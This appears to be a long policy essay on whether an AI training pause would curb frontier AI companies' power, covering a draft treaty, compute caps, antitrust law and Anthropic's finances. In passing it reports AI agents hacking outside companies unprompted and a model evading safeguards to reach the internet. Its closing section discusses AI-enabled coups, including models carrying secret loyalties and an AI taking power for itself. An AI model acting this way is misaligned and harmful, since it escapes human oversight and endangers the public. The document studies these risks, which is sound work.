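# Whether governments could constrain large AI companies, and spread their power, during an AI pause

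## What an AI pause would stop and what it would leave running

An AI pause is a binding stop on training AI systems above a stated limit of capability or computing power. During training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Whoever holds the weights can then run the model as often as their hardware allows, and a pause in this sense would not stop them. It would most affect the few companies that train frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and the cloud firms that own most of the chips. These companies could not train models above the limit, but they would keep their existing models, the data centres that run them, and their paying customers.

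Much of what newspapers call a pause is a voluntary delay, which the word "binding" excludes. A company that postpones its own training or release can reverse that decision at any time. All the delays so far have been voluntary.

### From an open letter to company delays

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory stopped. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the systems of 2023 were too weak to deceive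 anyone or act coherently in the world, so a pause would have given safety researchers little to study.

By late 2025 the demand had grown. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and until the public wants it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) then drafted a treaty to show what such a ban could look like, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone.

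According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that their own models had hacked outside companies. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down and linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but governments did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

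On 30 November both Anthropic and OpenAI went further, Anthropic with a delay and OpenAI with a proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that neither company wants development to stop. OpenAI did not say who would verify its limits or name a penalty for crossing them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

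As of early December 2026, no binding halt appears to be in force anywhere. The evidence is indirect but consistent. Amodei was still asking for legislation on 30 November, the accord that leading companies signed with Trump is a promise to police themselves, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any wish to stop.

### Who decides, who checks and how it ends

A company, a legislature or a group of states can call a halt. The table compares the three kinds of halt, using the draft by Scher and colleagues to represent a treaty.

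| | Voluntary delay | National law | Treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's management | A legislature, or a regulator it empowers | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
| What must stop | Whatever the company names | Training above a limit, within one country's reach | Training above a limit and some research, in every member state |
| Who checks | The company, and any outsiders it lets in | Regulators and courts | Inspectors and intelligence services |
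| How it ends | When the company is satisfied | Repeal, an expiry date or a court ruling | By consensus of the governing states; one member can leave on 12 months' notice |

Anthropic's delay shows how much the company can decide for itself under the first column. It moved pretraining, the initial training stage, for its next model from November to January. According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said he would extend the delay if safety progress by January did not satisfy him. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training such a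 model, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable.

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* traces that decision to an internal model that got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Later that month, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company spoke of a "real competitive cost" and complained that it could not tell whether its rivals held to comparable standards.

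Outsiders have the same difficulty with OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but fair blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The blogger does believe that Anthropic delayed something. The company had already told investors in its listing prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, and updated its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, but the evidence is weak. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, when index funds had to buy the stock.

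Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as an employee, which would answer part of this objection. So far the evaluators are getting less access than promised, according to a 2 December commentary in the newsletter thezvi, because the companies also need to protect their intellectual property.

A national law would take the decision away from the company. Congress could forbid training above a limit outright, or let an agency block it case by case when safety work has not kept up, which is closer to what Amodei has in mind. But a national law would not stop developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer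 would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, but the first is close to Amodei's figure for the American lead, which is rarely more than six to twelve months.

A treaty can extend limits on AI companies across borders, but countries still need national laws to bind those companies. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had to pass an implementing act in 1998 before the rules bound American firms. It also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. So even under a treaty, the government of the country where a company has its headquarters would be mainly responsible for constraining it.

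### The terms of one draft treaty

Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Their draft sets these limits:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Prior report, approved methods only, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
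| Above 10²³, when retraining a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The ceiling is low. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. Those models stay legal, and their owners may keep adjusting them within the limit of 10²³ operations.

The rules on chips follow from these numbers. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia AI chips that cost about $30,000 each in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at half their peak speed in a low-precision format. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. That is too slow to be much of a threat, so Scher and colleagues set the limit at sixteen H100s or their equivalent. Owners would have 120 days to move any larger cluster to a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments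 would track every new AI chip from the factory to its final rack. If inspectors could not establish what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

A limit on compute alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, and a training run of about 1.2 × 10²² operations, barely large enough to be inspected, would produce a model that takes 10²⁴ today. So the draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread over scattered chips, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these restrictions but see no way to avoid them.

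The United States and China would form an executive council and each hold a veto. Other states might join the council later. The treaty has no end date. Its designers expect it to last, potentially for decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems act as people intend) and controls on misuse are strong. They suggest that world leaders may also want to see progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions. A state that leaves early must give up or disable its large chip clusters.

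Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for these measures does not exist. Their draft also leaves the use of existing models largely free because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, however, Amodei described AI's ability to build the next generation of AI as the main reason for the field's acceleration. By the same reasoning, the draft would then need to control use as well as training, which Scher and colleagues describe as more invasive.

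### What continues

Under the draft as written, a leading company would lose its research programme on more capable general models and keep nearly everything else:

- It could go on selling access to its existing models. Scher and colleagues name ChatGPT as a legitimate use of the chips.
- It would keep its data centres. Large ones stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors inside. Chip factories keep producing, and sales between member states enjoy a presumption of approval, although the council may cap yearly output.
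- It could train smaller models, and with permission even exceed the ceiling for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.
- It could get more out of old models by prompting them better, since that changes no parameters.
- It would keep its profits. None of the fifteen articles touches prices, mergers, dividends or lobbying.

Its staff could also use the models for any internal work, from accounting to sales strategy, except the restricted research.

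### Four kinds of concentrated power

Power is concentrated when a few people or organizations can make decisions for many others who cannot check or replace them. For AI companies, it helps to distinguish four kinds of concentrated power, because a government might reduce one without changing the others.

A company has power over markets when it can set prices and terms because buyers have no alternative. In September Alberto judged that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated frontier AI progress and that the others would struggle to catch up.

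Power over infrastructure belongs to whoever controls what everyone else needs to build or run AI. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan has around 90% of the market for making those chips.

Companies have power over politics when they can shape the rules meant to bind them. The accord with Trump is a mild example, since the signatories agreed to police their own models.

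Power over the use of force is the ability to coerce or do damage, which states normally try to keep for themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A company with such models could presumably order an attack, and so could a government that took the models over.

OpenAI has argued that competition helps keep power from concentrating in a single organisation, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The argument is fair for markets but weaker for supply chains and lobbying, since four rival developers may all buy from the same chipmaker and may all want the same clause removed from a bill.

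### Why stopping development does not settle who holds power

To enforce a halt, a government needs to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Limiting a company's power requires knowledge of its contracts, prices, ownership and political spending, and the authority to change them. Different officials handle these jobs under different statutes. An inspector could visit a data centre every day for ten years and find no forbidden training run, while its owner bought competitors and became the only supplier of software that hospitals and ministries cannot do without.

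Scher and colleagues would reply that the halt is itself a limit on power, and the most important one available. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. A halt prevents that while it lasts. This seems right if such a system is feasible, but the argument concerns power that nobody has yet. The draft has almost nothing on the power that companies already hold, and it treats concentration of power as a problem that leaders may wish to solve before they lift the halt.

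The two tasks can even conflict. Inspectors would rather watch a few big sites than thousands of small ones, so the draft lets the treaty's technical body order states to consolidate their chips further. A university or start-up with a cluster of a hundred chips might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a great burden, because many customers already rent computing power from the cloud. The university or start-up would still own its chips, but it would depend on the data centre's operator for access, and that operator may well be one of the companies whose power the government had hoped to limit.

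## How a halt changes the leading companies' market power

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its accounts give the clearest view of what a leading AI company owns. Google and Meta also publish accounts, but their AI work is part of much larger advertising businesses. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed sources.

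### What the companies hold

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times what it was in the same period a year earlier. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), $11.56 billion of that came in the second quarter, more than twice the company's combined revenue for 2023, 2024 and 2025. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that Anthropic told prospective investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion.

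Probably none of these numbers have been audited. American rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year. The third-quarter figure was not among the first-half results in the prospectus.

Little of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half came from running the business. About $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, which became a larger liability as the company became more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

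Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. The sale and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the listing the biggest in history. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the private buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or rent them out, and Anthropic will pay some of their money back to them for compute.

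The figures for OpenAI are much less reliable. In October, a Reuters source cited by The Paypers said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. Axios had already reported a figure near $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. Unless the two figures measure different things, at least one is wrong. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

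Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September. So did over 30% of the Global 2000, a worldwide list of large companies. In all, more than 11,900 customers spent that much, up from about 950 a year before, and roughly 250 of them spent at least $10 million. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

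These customers can leave more easily than one would expect from the numbers. Most pay for what they use and have not signed long contracts (Outlook Business, *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that much of its revenue comes from a fairly small number of customers and sales channels.

Anthropic's own obligations run for much longer. It spent $8.9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, and has signed contracts for far more. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft prospectus, lists the commitments by supplier: $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's, $31 billion to Microsoft, $86 billion for Nvidia chips rented through smaller firms,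 and over $160 billion for Google chips leased through Broadcom. Published totals differ because reporters count different things.

| Reported by | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IBTimes UK | At least $265.6 billion | Fixed or guaranteed minimum payments up to June 2030 |
| Outlook Business | About $417 billion | Future minimum payments, largely for equipment, data-centre leases and cloud services |
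| Asianet Newsable | About $450 billion | Contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, over seven to ten years |
| Kahawatungu | About $637 billion | All named compute contracts, added up |

Anthropic therefore has great power in its market but much less over its suppliers. Asianet Newsable also reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have not sold it all the capacity it needs. Other AI companies are raising money on a similar scale. In October Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

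A halt on training would leave nearly all of this in place, including the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June, before the listing. The chips used to train models can mostly be used to serve customers instead. A halt would also not change who controls Anthropic. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, while a separate trust elects most of the board.

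During a halt, the leading companies would lose the prospect of a better product next year, which their share prices depend on. Whether they would also lose their lead depends on what the law allows everyone else to do.

### A cap on capability

If a law banned models more capable than today's best but let every developer train up to that level, the leading companies would have to stop advancing while their rivals could continue until they caught up.

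Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run them, were about four months behind the frontier. Their developers would catch up in roughly four months if they kept up their pace while the leading companies were halted. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports an estimate by David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a company a year behind would lose little by waiting, since the frontier would no longer advance.

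That is a short time, but the estimate rests on several assumptions. Rivals might slow down if investors lost interest in paying for a model that could at best equal somebody else's, and at half the old pace they would need eight months to catch up instead of four. The estimate also covers only released models, and a leader may have a better one that it uses only internally. Since a developer cannot know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, cautious rivals would probably stop somewhat short of the capability limit.

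A halt's effect on market power depends most on where lawmakers set the limit on training new models. If they set it below the leader's best model and let the leader keep that model, rivals would train up to the limit and remain permanently behind.

### A cap on compute

Measuring capability is hard, so a law might limit the number of operations in a training run instead. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ operations and the leader has already trained its best model with 5 × 10²⁶. (The second number is an illustration, since the leading American developers mostly keep theirs secret.) The leader keeps its model, but a rival can legally use only a fiftieth as much compute to train its own and has to wait for better training methods to make up the difference.

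If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the cap would achieve as much after one year as 3 × 10²⁵ operations do today, after two years as much as 9 × 10²⁵, and after three as much as 2.7 × 10²⁶. It would pass the leader's 5 × 10²⁶ after about 3.6 years, or after about 2.2 years if methods improved sixfold a year. In general, if the leader's run used G times as many operations as the cap allows and methods improve r-fold a year, rivals would need log G ÷ log r years to catch up.

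The table shows the wait under other caps, with the leader at 5 × 10²⁶ in every case. The slowest rate allows for the possibility that the cap slows research, since researchers often test new methods on large runs.

| Cap on a training run | Gap | 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 5-fold | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 50-fold | 9.6 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
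| 10²⁴ operations | 500-fold | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |

A stricter cap therefore gives the leader a longer advantage, which is a problem for anyone who wants both a strict halt and less concentrated power. The last row uses the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but that treaty would also restrict the research that closes the gap.

The calculation assumes that rivals know the best methods, but companies guard them. A rival whose methods are a year behind the leader's would need a year longer, though it might need less if it hired the right people. Some improvements may also work only in runs larger than the cap allows, in which case progress would be slower than the historical rate.

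The leader can use the same years to train new models at the cap with its own methods. If those methods are better than anyone else's, it will be the first to match its old model within the limit, and it may have a better model by the time rivals do the same. By then it would have lost its 50-fold advantage in compute but kept any advantage in methods, which would probably be a lead of months. It could also pull further ahead if the law let it keep retraining the old model.

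### A ban that includes research

If the law forbids research into better training methods as well as large training runs, the company that leads when the ban takes effect will stay ahead until the ban ends, because rivals would have to break the law to overtake it.

A ban that froze the leader's advantage would be the worst case for newcomers, but it might be bearable for companies already close behind. Today a four-month lead keeps its value because the leader has a newer model on sale by the time rivals match its last one. Under a ban, buyers would choose year after year between the same two products, one somewhat better than the other, and many would take the cheaper one. If the second-best model were open-weight, any company with chips could sell access to it, which would limit how much the leader could charge for ordinary work. The leader could still charge a great deal for tasks that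 only its own model can do.

The ban also freezes the number of competitors, and people close to the Trump administration disagree about that number. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), the White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and saw no concentration problem. Six months later David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, spoke of a duopoly. Buyers would still have real choice if the ban froze a market where five companies had been overtaking one another every few weeks, but if there were only two, they would find it much easier to raise prices together without discussing it.

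### Copying the leader

A rival can shorten the wait under any of these designs through distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This usually takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a compute cap does less to stop it.

A halt would make copying the leading company's model more worthwhile. At present a copied model is out of date within months. If the leader's model stayed the best legal one for three years, a rival could take its time collecting the model's answers to train its own, and even an imperfect copy would keep its value. Leading companies generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models, and they can close the accounts of anyone they catch. They could also sell their best model only to customers they trust, which would protect their lead but reduce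 their revenue.

Governments would have to decide whether a halt forbids distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Forbidding it would protect the leading company. Allowing it up to the level of existing models would help competition, but would also spread dangerous abilities more widely. Under the draft treaty, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may use only approved methods, so whether distillation on that scale is allowed would depend on the inspectors.

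### The argument that a halt entrenches the leaders

Bellamy told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, said that rivals who cannot offer a better product are then locked out and can either sell themselves to the dominant company or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a privately arranged blanket slowdown would protect the few laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution.

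Bellamy and Frosst work for competitors of the leading companies, so they have a stake in the outcome, while Bedoya has no such obvious stake. Frosst's complaint also applies more to a compulsory freeze than to a private one. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow down, Cohere would not be bound by the agreement and could use the time to catch up. A slowdown preserves the leaders' advantage only if it also holds back their followers, which normally requires a law.

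Several conservative writers object that laws restricting AI would protect the largest companies. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* attacks the left-wing senator's proposed pause and compares it to India's "License Raj", the system of permits that governed Indian business for decades. Big companies there hired lawyers and made friends in government, and their licences gave them an advantage over companies without one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar case against Amodei's milder proposals. It argues that only rich companies can afford to comply with burdensome rules, so the rules will keep out newcomers, including the makers of open models that may be the leaders' most serious long-term competition.

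How much compliance costs matter depends on where the rules begin. The draft treaty requires no paperwork below 10²² operations, so most small companies would have no compliance costs. A start-up trying to challenge Anthropic would be far above that level and would need both inspections and permission. For such a company, compliance costs may be a smaller problem than the ceiling, which would prevent it from building a competitive model.

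The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes a pause on security grounds. In an August commentary on the Hugging Face attack, it argues that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more human work, so defenders need the strongest models to stay ahead. If that is right, every bank and hospital that wanted the best defence during a halt would have to buy it from one of the companies that already had a frontier model, and could not easily refuse a price increase.

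Sacks made the sharpest accusation on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote in a post that a "duopoly" wanted antitrust law suspended. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), his challenge to the companies was that they can slow down without Washington's permission if they want to.

### Why a joint slowdown may need an antitrust exemption

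Sacks is right about a company acting alone. No law requires Anthropic to train its next model in November, and it didn't need anyone's permission to wait until January. An agreement between competitors raises different legal questions.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, or "per se", whatever their benefits. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to restrict output, since scarcity also raises prices. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, and would then have to find it illegal per se.

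A safety motive may not do much to protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that courts could not accept the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that said they had to stop competing because the race was unsafe would be making a rather similar argument, although a lawyer could answer that setting safety conditions for a particular kind of training is narrower than banning bids.

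Lawfare discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers are told the result. They then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk of such an agreement depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company takes fairly little risk if it reads a warning and decides for itself whether to pause, but much more if it has promised its competitors to stop.

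*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI labs that working together on safety could attract antitrust regulators, and quotes a request from Anthropic for guidance on what the law permits. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) in federal court. NPR reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would delay improvements to the AI subscriptions they pay for. Only days before the suit, the heads of these companies had publicly endorsed one another's calls to slow down. The claim is untested, but it shows that such statements can be enough to prompt a lawsuit.

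In the essay that started the debate, Amodei asked for a waiver to let rival laboratories talk about slowing down together, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). The heads of three of those rivals backed versions of the idea the same day. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

Suspicion of such talks is reasonable, because people who meet to discuss when to train their next models could easily move on to when to release them and what to charge. But experts quoted by Fortune (2026) said that a laboratory that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful competitors. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic has also argued that a company that pauses by itself falls behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. Anthropic's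 delay in November does not refute this, since six weeks is about as long as a company with a lead of a few months can wait without risking that lead. A waiver limited to talks about training limits, with officials present and a public record, would address part of the suspicion.

A binding halt needs no antitrust waiver, because a company that stops training to comply with a statute has made no agreement with its competitors for antitrust law to prohibit. Congress could therefore impose a halt and leave the antitrust laws fully in force. If companies still asked for an exemption, they would have to explain what they needed to discuss.

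### What a halt would cost the leaders

The usual answer to the argument that a halt would entrench the leading companies is that they have the most to lose from one. They are furthest ahead, so a halt gives everyone else time to catch up, and they have borrowed the most against future earnings.

Anthropic's finances support much of this. Its third-quarter revenue works out at about $67 billion a year, so on the first day of trading investors were paying between 19 and 27 times annual sales because they expected growth. The Paypers reports that even without a halt, prospective buyers cut their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to around $1.2 trillion in November. A law that stopped new frontier models for several years would probably lower the share price much more than a sell-off in technology stocks would. It would also hurt the founders, whose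 combined stake was worth about $150 billion at the offer price.

Anthropic's compute contracts are a more serious problem than the share price. The lowest reported total for the minimum payments is $265.6 billion up to June 2030, or roughly $66 billion a year over the four years from mid-2026. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, these payments alone would take up almost all of Anthropic's revenue.

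That case is pessimistic. Businesses have only begun to use the existing models, so revenue could keep growing through a halt. The payments are probably smaller at first and larger later, and Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November on top of the cash it already had. A halt would also save the company the cost of training the next model. Still, Anthropic signed these contracts expecting rapid growth, and slower growth would leave it dependent on the goodwill of its suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be well protected, because Anthropic cannot cancel and they can use the chips for their own models if it fails to pay. So a halt might move power from the developers to the owners of the chips without reducing the total.

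Smaller developers would not necessarily gain from the leaders' troubles. Once several companies sell equally good models, they compete on price, which gives an advantage to those that can sustain losses longest. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that further cuts are possible. A start-up that spent its last funds on catching up might then earn too little from its model to cover its costs.

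If a halt capped capabilities at the level of the best existing model, the leading companies would lose their technical advantage, as defenders of a halt argue. Rivals could catch up within a year, and customers who pay by use could switch, which would leave the leaders with expensive contracts and products no better than their rivals'. The leaders would still have the advantages in money and distribution that critics point to, though competition law can deal with those.

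A compute cap supports the critics' argument for as long as the gap lasts. A start-up that needs new funding every year or two would struggle to wait 3.6 years, so Bedoya's prediction that it would have to sell itself or close seems plausible. A company like Google can wait. Lawmakers could shorten the period by raising the cap, which would make it somewhat less safe, or by applying the limit to old models as well, so that the leader had to withdraw a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Few governments would want to force the withdrawal of software that half the Fortune 500 depends on.

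A ban on research would, as critics say, keep newcomers from catching up with the leading companies for as long as it lasted. The leaders would still lose their growth, so it is hard to believe they would ask for a ban to get rich. But once it was in force, they would have good reason to oppose any amendment that let others catch up.

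## Why it matters how capable AI is when development stops

A company that dominates its market can still lose in court. If it ignores the judgment, officials can freeze its bank accounts and police can enter its buildings. Governments have this power because millions of people pay taxes and many others carry out orders. A company or a ruler might use advanced AI to replace these people. The main argument that a halt favours governments is that an early enough halt would prevent this.

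*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. Large projects and companies depend on people in the same way. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

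Governments also have a selfish reason to look after people whose work they tax. States funded by oil or diamonds have less reason to, and many of them treat their citizens badly. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, worries that governments funded by AI companies would do the same. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she guessed that oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has stayed democratic, either because its institutions were already strong or because it depends less on oil. A commenter on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* argued that rich democracies do not become more autocratic when they find oil, but conceded that Norway was the only example.

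The timing of a halt matters because of this dependence on people. The old balance of power survives if development stops while companies and rulers still need their workers, but a halt after AI has replaced most workers may preserve a new balance in which the public has little to bargain with. Hadshar said in the interview that if AI stayed forever at its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Models have improved since then, but no published test suggests that they can run an army or a tax office.

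Hadshar also co-wrote the Forethought paper, so the agreement between these sources is weaker support than it looks.

### Which parts of the argument are already true

| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies and rulers need many people who can refuse | Observed |
| AI can replace those people | Observed for much of the coding at Anthropic; conjecture for soldiers, police and most officials |
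| AI will obey its owner, even when the order is illegal | Conjecture, with some recent evidence against it |
| A few people have the best AI to themselves | Observed, although their lead is usually a matter of months |
| Those people can use it to control a state | Conjecture |

Nobody knows when AI could replace most workers. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers' combined forecast was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The researchers also gave even odds that machines would fully automate human labour by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly shows how unreliable such forecasts are.

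Armies may be slow to automate because they buy equipment slowly and distrust new technology. Hadshar warns that a war could then force an army to adopt AI systems in a hurry, when years of delay have left it with little practice in checking them. Forecasters on the website Metaculus give a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

AI will also not replace all workers at once. Office work may go first, and Hadshar accepts that manual workers could gain bargaining power for a while. A halt during that period would leave programmers and analysts with less bargaining power than they have today, but soldiers and electricians with at least as much. That would be a fairly good time for a government to halt development, because it would still depend on the people who can physically prevent it or a company from doing something outrageous.

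Forethought's argument also depends on AI being obedient. Forethought worries about models that are openly loyal to one leader, and about models with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve everyone but actually serve one person. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought described this deception as basic and easy to discover.

Companies currently struggle to make their models obey. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This makes it risky to use AI to seize power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to control it, so the AI could take power for itself.

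A halt that gives researchers time to solve alignment, as its supporters want, could also make a coup easier. If researchers learn to make AI do whatever its owner wants, they will have removed one of the main obstacles to a coup. Forethought proposes training models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone, including their owners, seize power.

### How a company could seize power

Forethought describes several ways the head of an AI company could take over a country. Heads of government could use similar methods, and would already have legal command of the army.

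- The chief executive replaces most of the company's engineers with AI and tells it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. Each model passes the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually the army buys robots that run on these models, and the chief executive orders them to seize the capital.
- The company develops much better hacking tools than anyone else and uses them to disable or take over many of the army's autonomous weapons at once. This is easier if the weapons share the same software and therefore the same flaws.
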